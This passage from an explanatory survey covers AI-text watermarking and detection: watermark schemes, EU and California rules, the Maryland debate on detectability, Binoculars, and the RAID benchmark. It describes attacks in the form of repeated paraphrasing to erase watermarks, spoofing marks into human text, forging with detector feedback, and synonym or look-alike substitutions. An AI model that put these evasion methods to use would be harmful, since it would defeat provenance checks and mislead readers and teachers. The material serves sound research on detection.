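where P_w is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "big" has probability 0.7 and "large" 0.3, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. The two values are 0.10 and 0.70, so the software writes "large". Chosen tokens tend to have high random numbers, while in human text those numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Aaronson scored each token by −log(1 − U). Li and colleagues proved that this isn't the most efficient score and derived a better one, which did at least as well in their experiments and sometimes detected more. They also found the best score for a second watermark, based on another standard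 sampling method.

### Removing the green list's bias

Unlike Gumbel-max, the green-list watermark is *biased*, meaning that some tokens appear more or less often than they would without a watermark, even averaged over the random numbers. Suppose a common word has a probability of 90 percent and a rare one 10 percent, and each is equally likely to be green or red. With δ = 2, the rare word's probability is 45 percent when only it is green, 1.5 percent when only the common word is, and 10 percent otherwise. Its average probability is about 17 percent, so the watermark makes rare words more frequent.

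But Gumbel-max has its own fault. The same preceding tokens always lead to the same choice, so the text can become repetitive. In *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for a method with neither fault. Yangxinyu Xie, Li and Su were at Penn, Tanwi Mallick at Argonne National Laboratory and Ruixun Zhang at Peking University.

Their software adds up the model's probabilities for all green tokens to get a total, P_G, and uses the key to produce a number ζ between 0 and 1. If ζ is at most P_G, the software samples from the green list in proportion to the original probabilities. Otherwise it samples from the red list in the same way. A green token therefore appears with probability P_G, as it would without the watermark, and the rare word in the example still has a 10 percent probability.

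A detector can no longer find the mark by looking for a surplus of green tokens, but it can use the values of ζ. If the green list has a total probability of 60 percent at every step, every green token in marked text has a ζ below 0.6, and these values average 0.3. In human text, ζ can be anything from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5.

Xie and colleagues also worked out how weak the signal can become before detection fails. Suppose that after editing, a share n^(−p) of a text's n tokens still carries the mark, and that the red list has a total probability of n^(−q). As n grows, reliable detection is possible if p + 2q is below 1 and impossible if it is above 1. A test that adds up the values of ζ needs a stronger signal, with p + q below 0.5. Another method, *higher criticism*, tests for an excess of extreme values. It works up to the theoretical limit and doesn't require the model's probabilities.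 But the simpler sum was more robust on short texts in experiments, so higher criticism's theoretical advantage may not help much with a student essay.

### SynthID-Text and the watermarks in use

Google's SynthID-Text also avoids bias, using a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, a secret key gives about half the vocabulary a score of 1 and the rest 0. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. In the example above, the rare word would have a 19 percent chance of winning a single match when only it scores 1, a 1 percent chance when only the common word does, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. The average is exactly 10 percent. The detector adds up the scores that the tokens in a text would have received.

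*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 rounds in its version of SynthID-Text. The paper notes that Google's method stops marking when the same preceding tokens recur in a response, which prevents the repetition that occurred with Gumbel-max. Schneier's short note on the release of SynthID-Text, *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* (2024), called the method "pretty good" because it can detect the mark in as few as 200 tokens.

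Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic announced that "future Claude models will generate text that contains a watermark", according to Bergmann's *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (2026). Wprost's *Jak działa magiczny znak wodny na tekstach AI?* says that the watermarking applies worldwide and that older Claude models were due to get it by December 2. It also mentions reports that Anthropic uses SynthID-Text.

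OpenAI took longer, and Tarantola, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that it hesitated over an earlier watermark partly because 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would switch to another chatbot. In October 2026 it announced that it would watermark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let developers elsewhere opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). Its method, textGrain, uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into blocks and limits how much randomness the watermark can remove from the model's choices. Li, Long and Su of the Penn framework co-wrote the technical report, which Milis and colleagues cite.

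All these companies chose methods designed to preserve the model's probabilities, so the green list has been more influential as a research standard than as a product. OpenAI's published results are weaker than Maryland's. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, but only 17 percent after a quarter of the words change. Wprost reports a drop from 92 to 66 percent when synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, evidently in a different test.

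### Chat models and other languages

The type of model may explain part of the difference between OpenAI's and Maryland's results. OPT-1.3B is a *base model*, which continues a text, while chat models are trained further to follow instructions. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested six watermarks on both kinds of model in eleven languages. The table gives the average share of marked texts detected when all languages use the same threshold, with the lowest share for any language in brackets.

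| Model family | Green list, base | SynthID-Text, base | Green list, chat | SynthID-Text, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 99.2% (97.8%) | 100.0% (99.8%) | 62.6% (38.6%) | 90.5% (78.2%) |
| Gemma | 96.9% (93.4%) | 100.0% (99.8%) | 38.9% (22.2%) | 60.2% (42.2%) |
| Qwen | 96.5% (88.0%) | 99.7% (99.0%) | 68.9% (51.0%) | 94.1% (79.2%) |

Both watermarks did very well on base models, but the green list missed much of the text from chat models. Chat models are often more certain of their next word, which would weaken the mark, as the entropy theorem predicts. However, the base models continued translated sentences while the chat models answered questions written by native speakers, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the drop.

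The signal persisted even when detection rates were low. On the Gemma chat model, the green list had an average AUROC of 0.90, although its detector detected only 39 percent of texts. Sometimes the main problem was the threshold. A variant with one fixed green list for all contexts detected no texts from the Gemma base model in any language, despite an AUROC of 0.986. Setting a separate threshold for each language raised its detection rate to 80 percent.

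Detection rates differed mostly by language family, and English didn't always have the highest rate. With a watermark designed to survive translation, the detector caught 82 percent of Hindi texts from the Qwen base model and 17 percent of English ones.

### Public detectors and open models

Maryland's team proposed that providers could either publish the detector or keep it behind a secure service. Most providers keep it private, because an attacker could use a public detector to guide edits that remove the mark or to forge the mark in someone else's writing. Milis and colleagues at Meta and Maryland measured how much a public detector would help attackers. The table shows how often attackers succeeded against the green list by rewriting whole texts, when the detector had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

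| What the detector reveals | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (private detector) | 90.1% | 0.4% |
| A yes-or-no answer | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| A score for every token | 100.0% | 78.6% |

A public detector that gives only a yes-or-no answer helps attackers little, since rewriting already removes the watermark in most cases. One that scores every token makes forgery much easier. As a compromise, the team marks about half the tokens with one key and the rest with another, and publishes only the first key. An attacker guided by the public detector changes one signal more than the other, and the provider can notice the imbalance. This check works less well against attackers who know about it. In the worst case tested, 45 percent of forgeries by word substitution still passed it.

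None of this helps if users can run the model themselves, because they can switch the watermark off. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, built a version of the green list into the weights of the model's last layer. They report detecting at least 99 percent of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The developer must keep the original weights secret, so the method can't protect models whose unmarked weights are already public.

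### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially change the user's material, are exempt.

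The marking duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) attributes the later deadline to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since July 27. The duty now covers both new and existing systems. Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026) reports that it also binds companies outside the EU if people use the output in the EU, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

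The law doesn't specifically require a watermark. Providers can attach metadata to an image file, but metadata is lost when text is copied and pasted, so a pattern in the words is the obvious choice for chatbots. Following a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 companies and organizations had signed by the end of July, is one recognized way to show compliance. Providers that choose another way must show that it meets the requirements, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

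Some published material needs a visible label even if it carries a hidden mark. Businesses and professionals must label deepfakes, and they must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Hamit reports that checking only the spelling, grammar or formatting doesn't count as review.

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it doesn't require them to mark text.

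## The Maryland dispute over whether AI text can be reliably detected

In 2023 three teams at the University of Maryland published different answers on whether software can reliably tell AI-written text from human writing. In March, Soheil Feizi's group argued that it can't, and that detection will get harder as language models improve. In April, a team that included Furong Huang, Dinesh Manocha and Amrit Singh Bedi replied that detection is nearly always possible with enough text. Tom Goldstein's group tested how well its green-list watermark, which nudges a model toward a pseudo-random part of the vocabulary, survives rewriting by software and by people. The theorems are compatible with one another, and so are most of the measurements. The teams still disagree about how much text a detector will have available and how good paraphrasing software will become.

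### Erasing the watermark by paraphrasing

The green-list watermark depends on which tokens follow which, so rewording a text breaks up the pattern even if the meaning stays the same. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* on news passages of about 300 tokens, 1,000 from a watermarked model and 1,000 from human writers. Paraphrasing software rewrote each watermarked passage, then rewrote its own output, up to five times. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, repeated paraphrasing cut the share of watermarked passages the detector caught from 99.3 to 9.7 percent.

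A single paraphrase reduced detection much less than repeated paraphrasing did. In one experiment, one round lowered the detection rate from 99.8 percent to 80.7 percent with DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, and to 54.6 percent with a Llama 2 chat model. Two rounds brought it below 50 percent in every setting. The attack worked best when the attacker could query the detector and keep the lowest-scoring version, which reduced detection of one model's text to 4 percent. Shorter texts were also harder to detect after paraphrasing. On watermarked passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the detector did about as well as guessing after repeated rounds.

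Paraphrasing also weakened other kinds of detector. Five rounds reduced the detection rate for a different watermark, designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged, from 98.8 percent to 26.4 percent. DetectGPT, which needs no watermark and checks whether a model assigns a text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it, dropped from an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.598 after one pass through a small paraphraser. A retrieval detector, which stores everything a model writes and searches the store for close matches, withstood one round of DIPPER, but five rounds reduced its accuracy to below about 60 percent.

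### What paraphrasing does to the meaning

Removing a watermark does an attacker little good if it ruins the text. Sadasivan and colleagues had crowdworkers compare 20 watermarked passages with their paraphrases after each round of paraphrasing. The table gives the share of ratings that were 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Paraphraser | Content, all rounds | Content, fifth round | Grammar, all rounds | Grammar, fifth round |
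|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER | 70% | 61% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 2 | 83% | 80% | 88% | 83% |

Paraphrasing keeps the text fluent but changes some of the facts. A content rating of 4 still allows errors in minor details, and DIPPER's paraphrases received the top rating only 35 percent of the time. Some published examples contain more serious errors than the ratings indicate. In one, DIPPER changed the removal of a patient's appendix to the removal of a large cancer. In another, Llama 2 rewrote a report about an Irish women's soccer team, and by the third round the opponents the team had beaten had changed from Bulgaria and Greece to Spain and Scotland.

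The researchers also had a language model answer questions about 200 passages. It did about as well with the paraphrased passages as with the originals, so most of the information probably survived. They argue that attackers could correct small errors by hand, and that someone writing social media posts might not mind them. A student would have to check every sentence, which makes cheating less convenient.

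### Making human text look watermarked

The opposite attack, *spoofing*, makes a detector flag text that a person wrote. An attacker might use it to attribute an offensive message to a company's chatbot. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times, recorded which words tended to follow which, and estimated the green lists for 181 common words. They then built a tool that suggested green words to a human writer.

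Against these forgeries, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, meaning that a genuine watermarked passage almost never outscored a forged one. The published sample forgery is clumsy and repetitive because its writer was limited to a few common words, but its z-score of 4.36 exceeded the usual detection threshold. The attack targeted the simplest form of the watermark, in which a single previous token determines the green list. Goldstein's group had already warned that an observer could learn those lists, and its later tests included a version that uses four previous tokens.

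Retrieval detectors are even easier to fool. A dishonest teacher could ask a chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay, which puts a close match into the provider's database. The detector would then flag the student's original as AI-generated, as it did in every test.

### A ceiling on every detector

Paraphrasing experiments apply only to the detectors tested, but Feizi's group also proved a limit on every possible detector, using the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event. Suppose 12 percent of AI essays and 2 percent of human essays contain a certain phrase. The TV is then at least 0.1, and would be higher if another test separated the essays better. TV ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

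For a detector with a fixed threshold, "the software flags this text" is an event. Its probabilities for AI and human text are the true and false positive rates, so they can differ by at most TV:

$$\text{TPR}\le\min(\text{FPR}+\text{TV},\;1)$$

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The inequality keeps this curve below a line that starts at a height of TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The space above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

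$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{(1-\text{TV})^2}{2}=\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column is probably more important for a teacher. A detector can catch 90 percent of AI essays while accusing only 1 percent of honest students if AI essays and human essays are almost completely different, but not otherwise.

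A watermark deliberately makes AI text different from human text, so the total variation distance (TV) between them can be close to 1, and the theorem's upper limit on detector performance is then too high to matter. Feizi's group therefore applied the theorem to paraphrased text. If the distribution of ways people might reword a passage is close to the distribution of ways paraphrasing software might, a detector that still flags the software's versions must also flag many of the human ones.

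### Whether better models write more like people

The prediction that detection will get harder assumes that more advanced models have a smaller TV from human text, which the theorem doesn't prove. The first version of the paper offered little evidence for this assumption. The final version tests it indirectly, because there are far too many possible texts for anyone to measure TV directly for real documents.

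In the first test, the researchers created a random source of three-token sequences and trained small networks to imitate it, so that they could calculate TV exactly. Larger networks had a smaller TV. In the second, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the resulting sequences for human web text with those for four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. TV again shrank as the models grew. But grouping tokens can only lower the measured TV or leave it unchanged, so the true distances may be much larger and may not shrink as models grow.

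GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate text, while chatbots are trained for other goals too. Goldstein's group pointed out that companies seldom want a model to write like a randomly chosen person. They may prefer unusually clear, factual and professional prose, which could make a better chatbot easier to recognize. The trends in the two tests are evidence for the premise, but they don't resolve this objection.

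### How more samples help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the ceiling but objected that it applies to a single sample. Someone trying to decide whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. The total variation distance between collections of human and AI posts grows with the size of the collections, and approaches 1 exponentially fast unless the two sources have identical distributions.

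A toy example shows why. Suppose a phrase appears in 55 percent of AI posts and 45 percent of human posts, and the posts are otherwise alike, so TV is 0.1. A detector guesses "AI" if the phrase appears in more than half of an account's posts. It is right 55 percent of the time with one post, about 84 percent with 100, about 98 percent with 400, and about 99.9 percent with 900. The expected gap between the AI and human counts grows in proportion to the number of posts, n, while random variation grows only with the square root of n. If TV is halved, the detector needs four times as many posts to be equally accurate.

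The general theorem states that reaching an AUROC of a requires

$$n=\Omega\left(\frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-a}\right)$$

independent samples, where Ω means "at least in proportion to" and leaves the constant open. For a TV of 0.1, the best detector has an AUROC of at most 0.595 on one sample. If the constant is 1, an AUROC of 0.99 takes 100 × 4.6, or about 460 samples. For a TV of 0.01 it would take 46,000. So "possible" can still mean impractical if models get very close to human writing.

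In the experiments, the AUROC of several existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as texts got longer, which supports the general trend. Light paraphrasing reduced detector performance by about 15 percent, but longer texts still helped. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC went from 0.73 on one text to 0.97 on two independent texts from the same source. That jump looks too large to come from the second text alone, since two texts would give about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. Pairing also creates more training examples, and the result would be inflated if any text appeared in both training and test pairs.

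### Correlated sentences and the single essay

The 1/TV² rule assumes independent samples, but Sadasivan and colleagues objected that sentences in a document are correlated. They added that a teacher can't ask a student to write several essays for one assignment, and that a person may edit some of a bot's posts.

Chakraborty and colleagues had a second theorem for dependent samples. It groups sentences by topic and gives each topic a number ρ, which is 0 if its sentences are independent and 1 if the earlier ones fully determine what to expect from the next. The required number of sentences becomes

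$$n=\Omega\big(A+B+\sqrt{AB}\big),\qquad B=\frac{1}{\text{TV}}\sum_j (c_j-1)\,\rho_j$$

where A is the requirement for independent samples and c is the number of sentences on each topic.

This correction can be large. Suppose a document covers ten topics with 50 sentences each, ρ is 0.1 throughout and TV is 0.1 per sentence. A is 460 as before and B is 490, so with a constant of 1 the detector needs about 1,430 sentences, but the document has only 500. Writing more about the same ten topics wouldn't help, because B would always be 10 less than the number of sentences, and the detector would still need more sentences than the document contains. The conclusion that detection is possible for any TV above zero therefore holds only if dependence is weak or separate texts are available.

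Whether AI text can be reliably detected in a single essay depends mostly on how much each AI sentence differs from human writing. If an essay has 40 sentences, generously assumed to be independent, the phrase test from the toy example is right about 74 percent of the time at a TV of 0.1 per sentence. That is far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. At a TV of 0.3 it is right about 98 percent of the time, but it would still falsely accuse one honest student in 50.

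The two theorems are compatible. The reply uses the same AUROC formula as Feizi's group, but with the total variation distance (TV) for a whole collection of samples instead of one sample. If a whole essay counts as one sample, its TV already includes the evidence from every sentence. The Huang, Manocha and Bedi team has the better argument about bots with hundreds of posts, while Feizi's group has the better argument about a teacher with one short essay.

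### Tests of the watermark on longer texts

Goldstein's group took the same view of length and applied it to watermarks. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should measure how much text a detector needs, because paraphrases nearly always reuse some phrases from the original. If tokens in a paraphrase are green slightly more often than chance, by a factor of 1 + ε, the expected z-score reaches a threshold z after

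$$T=\frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

tokens, where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 4, a paraphrase that is 35 percent green needs 300 tokens. One that is 30 percent green needs 1,200, and one that is 27 percent green needs 7,500. This is another inverse-square rule, like the one for samples. It also shows how an attacker can win, because no amount of text is enough if the green share drops all the way to 25 percent.

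The team had GPT-3.5 and DIPPER each paraphrase watermarked text once. AUROC was above 0.999 before the attack. Afterward it stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. The 600-token figure is less certain because paraphrasing shortened the longer texts to an average of about 500 tokens with DIPPER and 300 with GPT-3.5, leaving relatively few to measure at that length.

People were better at removing the mark. Fourteen graduate students rewrote watermarked answers to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length, and the best could win $100 gift certificates. The watermark was still detectable after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The team used a stronger watermark than in its main experiments, raising δ, the boost to green tokens, from 2 to 4, because the chat model's predictable answers otherwise carried too weak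 a mark.

Marked text was harder to find with the ordinary z-test when it was pasted into a human document, because the unmarked words dilute the count. The team's alternative, WinMax, searches for the stretch of text with the highest z-score, and it did much better when only a tenth of a document was marked. The retrieval detector equaled or beat the watermark on paraphrased text but did worse on pasted text.

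### Which results conflict

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing different tests.

| Team | Length in tokens | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues | About 300 | One round of DIPPER | 80.7% detected, 1% false positives |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | About 300 | Repeated paraphrasing | 9.7% detected, 1% false positives |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | About 200 | One machine paraphrase | AUROC above 0.85 |
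| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 600 | One machine paraphrase | AUROC above 0.9 |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | About 800 | Human rewriting | Detected on average, 0.001% false positives |

An AUROC above 0.9 and a 9.7 percent detection rate conflict less than they appear to, because they are different measures. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to catching only about 30 percent of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and 0.85 to about 20 percent. By this rough conversion, the single-round result from Feizi's group is more favorable to the watermark than the result from the group that invented it.

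Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that Feizi's argument assumes a perfect paraphraser, equally likely to produce any text with the same meaning, which doesn't exist yet. They add that even GPT-3.5 didn't erase the watermark of a much weaker model. Feizi's group expects paraphrasers to improve, and in its own tests software nearly erased the watermark from 300-token texts, with some loss of accuracy. Neither group has tested repeated machine paraphrasing on much longer texts.

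The groups also disagree about whether the ceiling explains why detectors fail without a watermark. Goldstein's group argues that these detectors fail because nobody has described how AI text differs from human text, even though the difference may be very large. Their example is a model whose random choices all come from a fixed number called a seed. The model gives only one answer to each prompt, so its total variation distance from human writing is nearly 1, but someone who doesn't know the seed still can't recognize its text.

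Sadasivan and colleagues replied with a version of the theorem for detectors that run in a reasonable time. Without the seed, such a detector gains almost nothing from this kind of difference, so the original ceiling still holds, apart from a negligible correction. This answers the objection for detectors that don't rely on a watermark. A watermark detector has the secret key, so its designers can make a small difference easy to find.

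The two groups disagree less about schools. Feizi's group warned that detectors could lead to false accusations of plagiarism. Goldstein's group wrote that such accusations are serious in a classroom and that even correct detections do little for students' learning. It considered watermarks more promising for tracing text across the internet or as one part of a system against spam and fake news.

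### Revisions and a 2026 test

Feizi and his colleagues softened their claims over time. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that their results indicate "the impossibility of developing reliable detectors in practical scenarios". In the final version, they replace impossibility with "hardness" and "hypothesize that reliable detection would get harder" as models become more powerful. They also concede that security methods needn't be foolproof.

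The evidence changed too. The first version tested the watermark on only 100 passages, with small paraphrasers that reduced the detector's accuracy from 97 percent to between 80 and 57 percent. Repeated paraphrasing with DIPPER, added later, made the case against watermarks much stronger. However, the results for some other detectors became less damaging. In the first version, paraphrasing cut the true positive rate of OpenAI's best trained detector from 100 to 60 percent. In the final version, the rate was 92 percent after one paraphrase, or 80 percent if the attacker could try ten and keep the best.

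Recent work supports both sides. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the green-list watermark that lets an organization check its own documents without showing them to the company that holds the key. It detected 99.4 percent of watermarked 200-token texts. At a target false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it flagged six of a million unmarked texts, fewer than the roughly ten expected. Very low false positive rates, which the 800-token result relies on, therefore seem achievable in practice.

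But paraphrasing substantially weakened every watermark that Luan and colleagues tested, and they recommend their own only for relatively intact text. Milis and colleagues likewise measured high removal rates for the green list. Luan and colleagues also showed that someone without the key could use exact feedback from a detector to assemble text that passes as watermarked. The attack worked against all three green-list detectors they tried.

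## Binoculars, RAID and detection without a watermark

A watermark detector finds only text that a provider has marked. For all other text, software has to rely on unintended differences between AI and human writing. In 2024 Goldstein's group published Binoculars, a detector that looks for such differences, and Callison-Burch's group at Penn tested it alongside eleven others on a large benchmark called RAID. The best detectors now make few mistakes on unedited text, but they do much worse on human writing that AI has polished and on AI writing that someone has disguised.

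### Perplexity and the missing prompt

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Researchers usually work with its logarithm:

$$\log\text{PPL}=-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln q_i(x_i)$$

Here L is the number of tokens and q_i(x_i) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a 50 percent probability adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a 1 percent probability adds 4.6. Training a language model minimizes this quantity, so models tend to write text with low perplexity, while people choose unlikely words more often. Some early detectors therefore treated low perplexity as a sign that AI wrote the text.

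Detection by perplexity alone fails when the detector doesn't have the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote when asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words are predictable given that request but very improbable without it. The paragraph's log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and AI text, so a detector that used only perplexity would classify it as human. Such a detector can also classify human text as AI-written when the text is predictable, such as a person's continuation of "1, 2, 3".

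### How Binoculars scores a text

Binoculars corrects for an odd subject by estimating how surprising a machine's own words would be at each point in the text. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version with further training to follow instructions. The estimate is the *cross-perplexity*:

$$\log\text{X-PPL}=-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}p_i(v)\,\ln q_i(v)$$

The inner sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, p is the probability from Falcon-7B, and q is the probability from Falcon-7B-Instruct. The result is the average surprise that the second model would register if the first had picked each next token. The Binoculars score is the ratio

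$$B=\frac{\log\text{PPL}}{\log\text{X-PPL}}$$

Human text scores about 1 on average, and Binoculars labels a text as AI if its score is below 0.901. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, so its cross-perplexity was about 3.0. GPT-4's words were surprising, but less so than Falcon-7B's would have been at the same points, so Binoculars correctly labeled the paragraph as AI. DetectGPT classified it as human, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave it a 49.71 percent score for AI authorship.

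The main tests used news, creative writing and student essays, with ChatGPT generating the AI texts. The table shows the share of AI texts that each measure detected at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent.

| Dataset | Perplexity alone | Cross-perplexity alone | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| News | 65% | 4% | 95% |
| Student essays | 78% | 25% | 98% |

These results support the paper's main claim that Binoculars detects over 90 percent of AI text at that false positive rate without training on ChatGPT's output. Hans and colleagues also tested it on continuations of news and medical text written by Llama 2 and Falcon, and on a large collection of answers from GPT-3 and GPT-4.

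A rate of 0.01 percent is one false alarm in 10,000 human texts, which is hard to verify. One chart of the news data shows 2,500 human texts, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.04 percent. A detector with five times the claimed rate would have more than a one-in-four chance of flagging none of them. The researchers also took these figures from each dataset's own score curve rather than from the fixed threshold of 0.901.

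### Where Binoculars makes mistakes

Text that models have memorized can look machine-made. The US Constitution has a log-perplexity of 0.668 and a log cross-perplexity of 0.879, so its Binoculars score, the ratio of the two, is 0.76. Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous texts, and Binoculars flagged three. They argue that this is consistent with the score, which measures how likely a language model is to produce the text. Flagging memorized text may be acceptable when searching for plagiarism, but not when removing AI text from a collection of historical documents.

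Binoculars did better on essays by non-native English writers than the team had feared. It correctly classified 99.67 percent of them, whether or not someone had corrected the grammar. Earlier research on a different set of essays, from an English proficiency test, had found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48 to 76 percent as AI-written. In languages that the Falcon models handle poorly, Binoculars raised few false alarms but missed much of the AI text.

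Newer models may be harder to detect. Binoculars detected about 90 percent of the GPT-4 answers in the large collection. But when the team generated new answers in March 2024, Binoculars missed 75 of 129 from GPT-4, or 58 percent, and only 4 of 129 from Google's Gemini.

The team considered only ordinary use, not attempts to evade detection. It saw the detector's success as evidence that current models imitate human writing imperfectly. If so, the theoretical upper bound on detector performance from Feizi's group would still be too high to limit detection of unedited text.

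### The RAID benchmark

Dugan and colleagues built a shared test for detectors. They collected nearly 15,000 human documents of eight kinds, including news articles, recipes, poems and Reddit posts, and had 11 models write texts with the same titles. They varied how the models chose each word and altered the results in 11 ways. The full set has more than 6 million texts.

RAID tested 12 detectors, four of them commercial, and set each one's threshold to flag 5 percent of the human-written documents. The table shows the share of unaltered AI texts that each of four detectors caught.

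| Detector | All 11 models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 71.0% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% |
| Winston | 71.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 46.1% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 28.9% |

Binoculars, which is free, did better overall than three of the four commercial products. All four detectors in the table recognized ChatGPT text well, but Winston and GPTZero missed most text from the Mistral base model. Dugan and colleagues infer that detectors do best on the models and kinds of writing in their training data.

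A false positive rate of 5 percent is too high for a school, but several detectors couldn't lower theirs past a certain point. ZeroGPT flagged at least 16.9 percent of human documents at any usable threshold. The minimum was 0.88 percent for Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, and 0.62 percent for Originality. Binoculars was the strongest detector at low false positive rates, which supports the Maryland team's emphasis on those rates.

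Small changes in how a model generates text greatly affected detection. A repetition penalty, a common setting that makes a model less likely to reuse words and can make its prose sound more human, lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points. In a test on news articles where no one was trying to fool a detector, Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote by always picking the most likely word, but only 0.1 percent of those that Mistral wrote with random sampling and the penalty.

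The altered texts came from a weak attacker, who had one attempt and knew nothing about the detector. Swapping words for synonyms still cut Binoculars's detection rate to 43.5 percent. Replacing letters with look-alikes cut Originality's rate to 9.3 percent but barely changed GPTZero's. Synonyms raised Originality's rate to 96.5 percent. Dugan and colleagues suspect that some alterations accidentally make a text more like a detector's training data.

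### Human writing polished by AI

Each text in RAID is written either by a human or by an AI, but many people now write a draft and have a chatbot tidy it. For *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five language models polish 300 human texts, with instructions ranging from extremely minor changes to major ones. They removed versions whose meaning differed too much from the original, which left about 14,700 texts, and ran these through 12 detectors.

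On average, the detectors flagged 46 percent of the texts polished by Llama 2, an older and smaller model, and 23 percent of those polished by the newer DeepSeek-V3. A student's risk of being accused could therefore depend on which chatbot polished their writing. Saha and Feizi think newer models write more like people. Llama 2 may also have changed more than it was told to. In one part of the study, over a third of its versions failed the check on meaning, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o.

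The commercial detectors also flagged many texts to which Llama 2 had made only extremely minor edits. ZeroGPT flagged 32 percent of them, Pangram 43 percent and GPTZero 65 percent. Many detectors couldn't tell light editing from heavy editing. One flagged 48 percent of texts with minor polishing and 52 percent with major polishing, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10 percent whether the polishing model was told to change 1 percent of the words or 75 percent.

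### Expert human readers

People who know what chatbot prose looks like can detect it better than most software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether 300 nonfiction articles, half from American publications and half written by AI, were human or machine work. Jenna Russell is at Maryland, Mohit Iyyer at Maryland and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Marzena Karpinska at Microsoft.

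Four readers who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, did little better than chance. They caught 57 percent of AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52 percent of human ones, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. One reader who edited AI text daily was nearly perfect, so the team recruited four more like that reader. The majority vote of these five experts misclassified one of 300 articles.

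The table compares the experts with three detectors. "Humanized" articles came from OpenAI's o1-pro with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro, humanized | All AI articles | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
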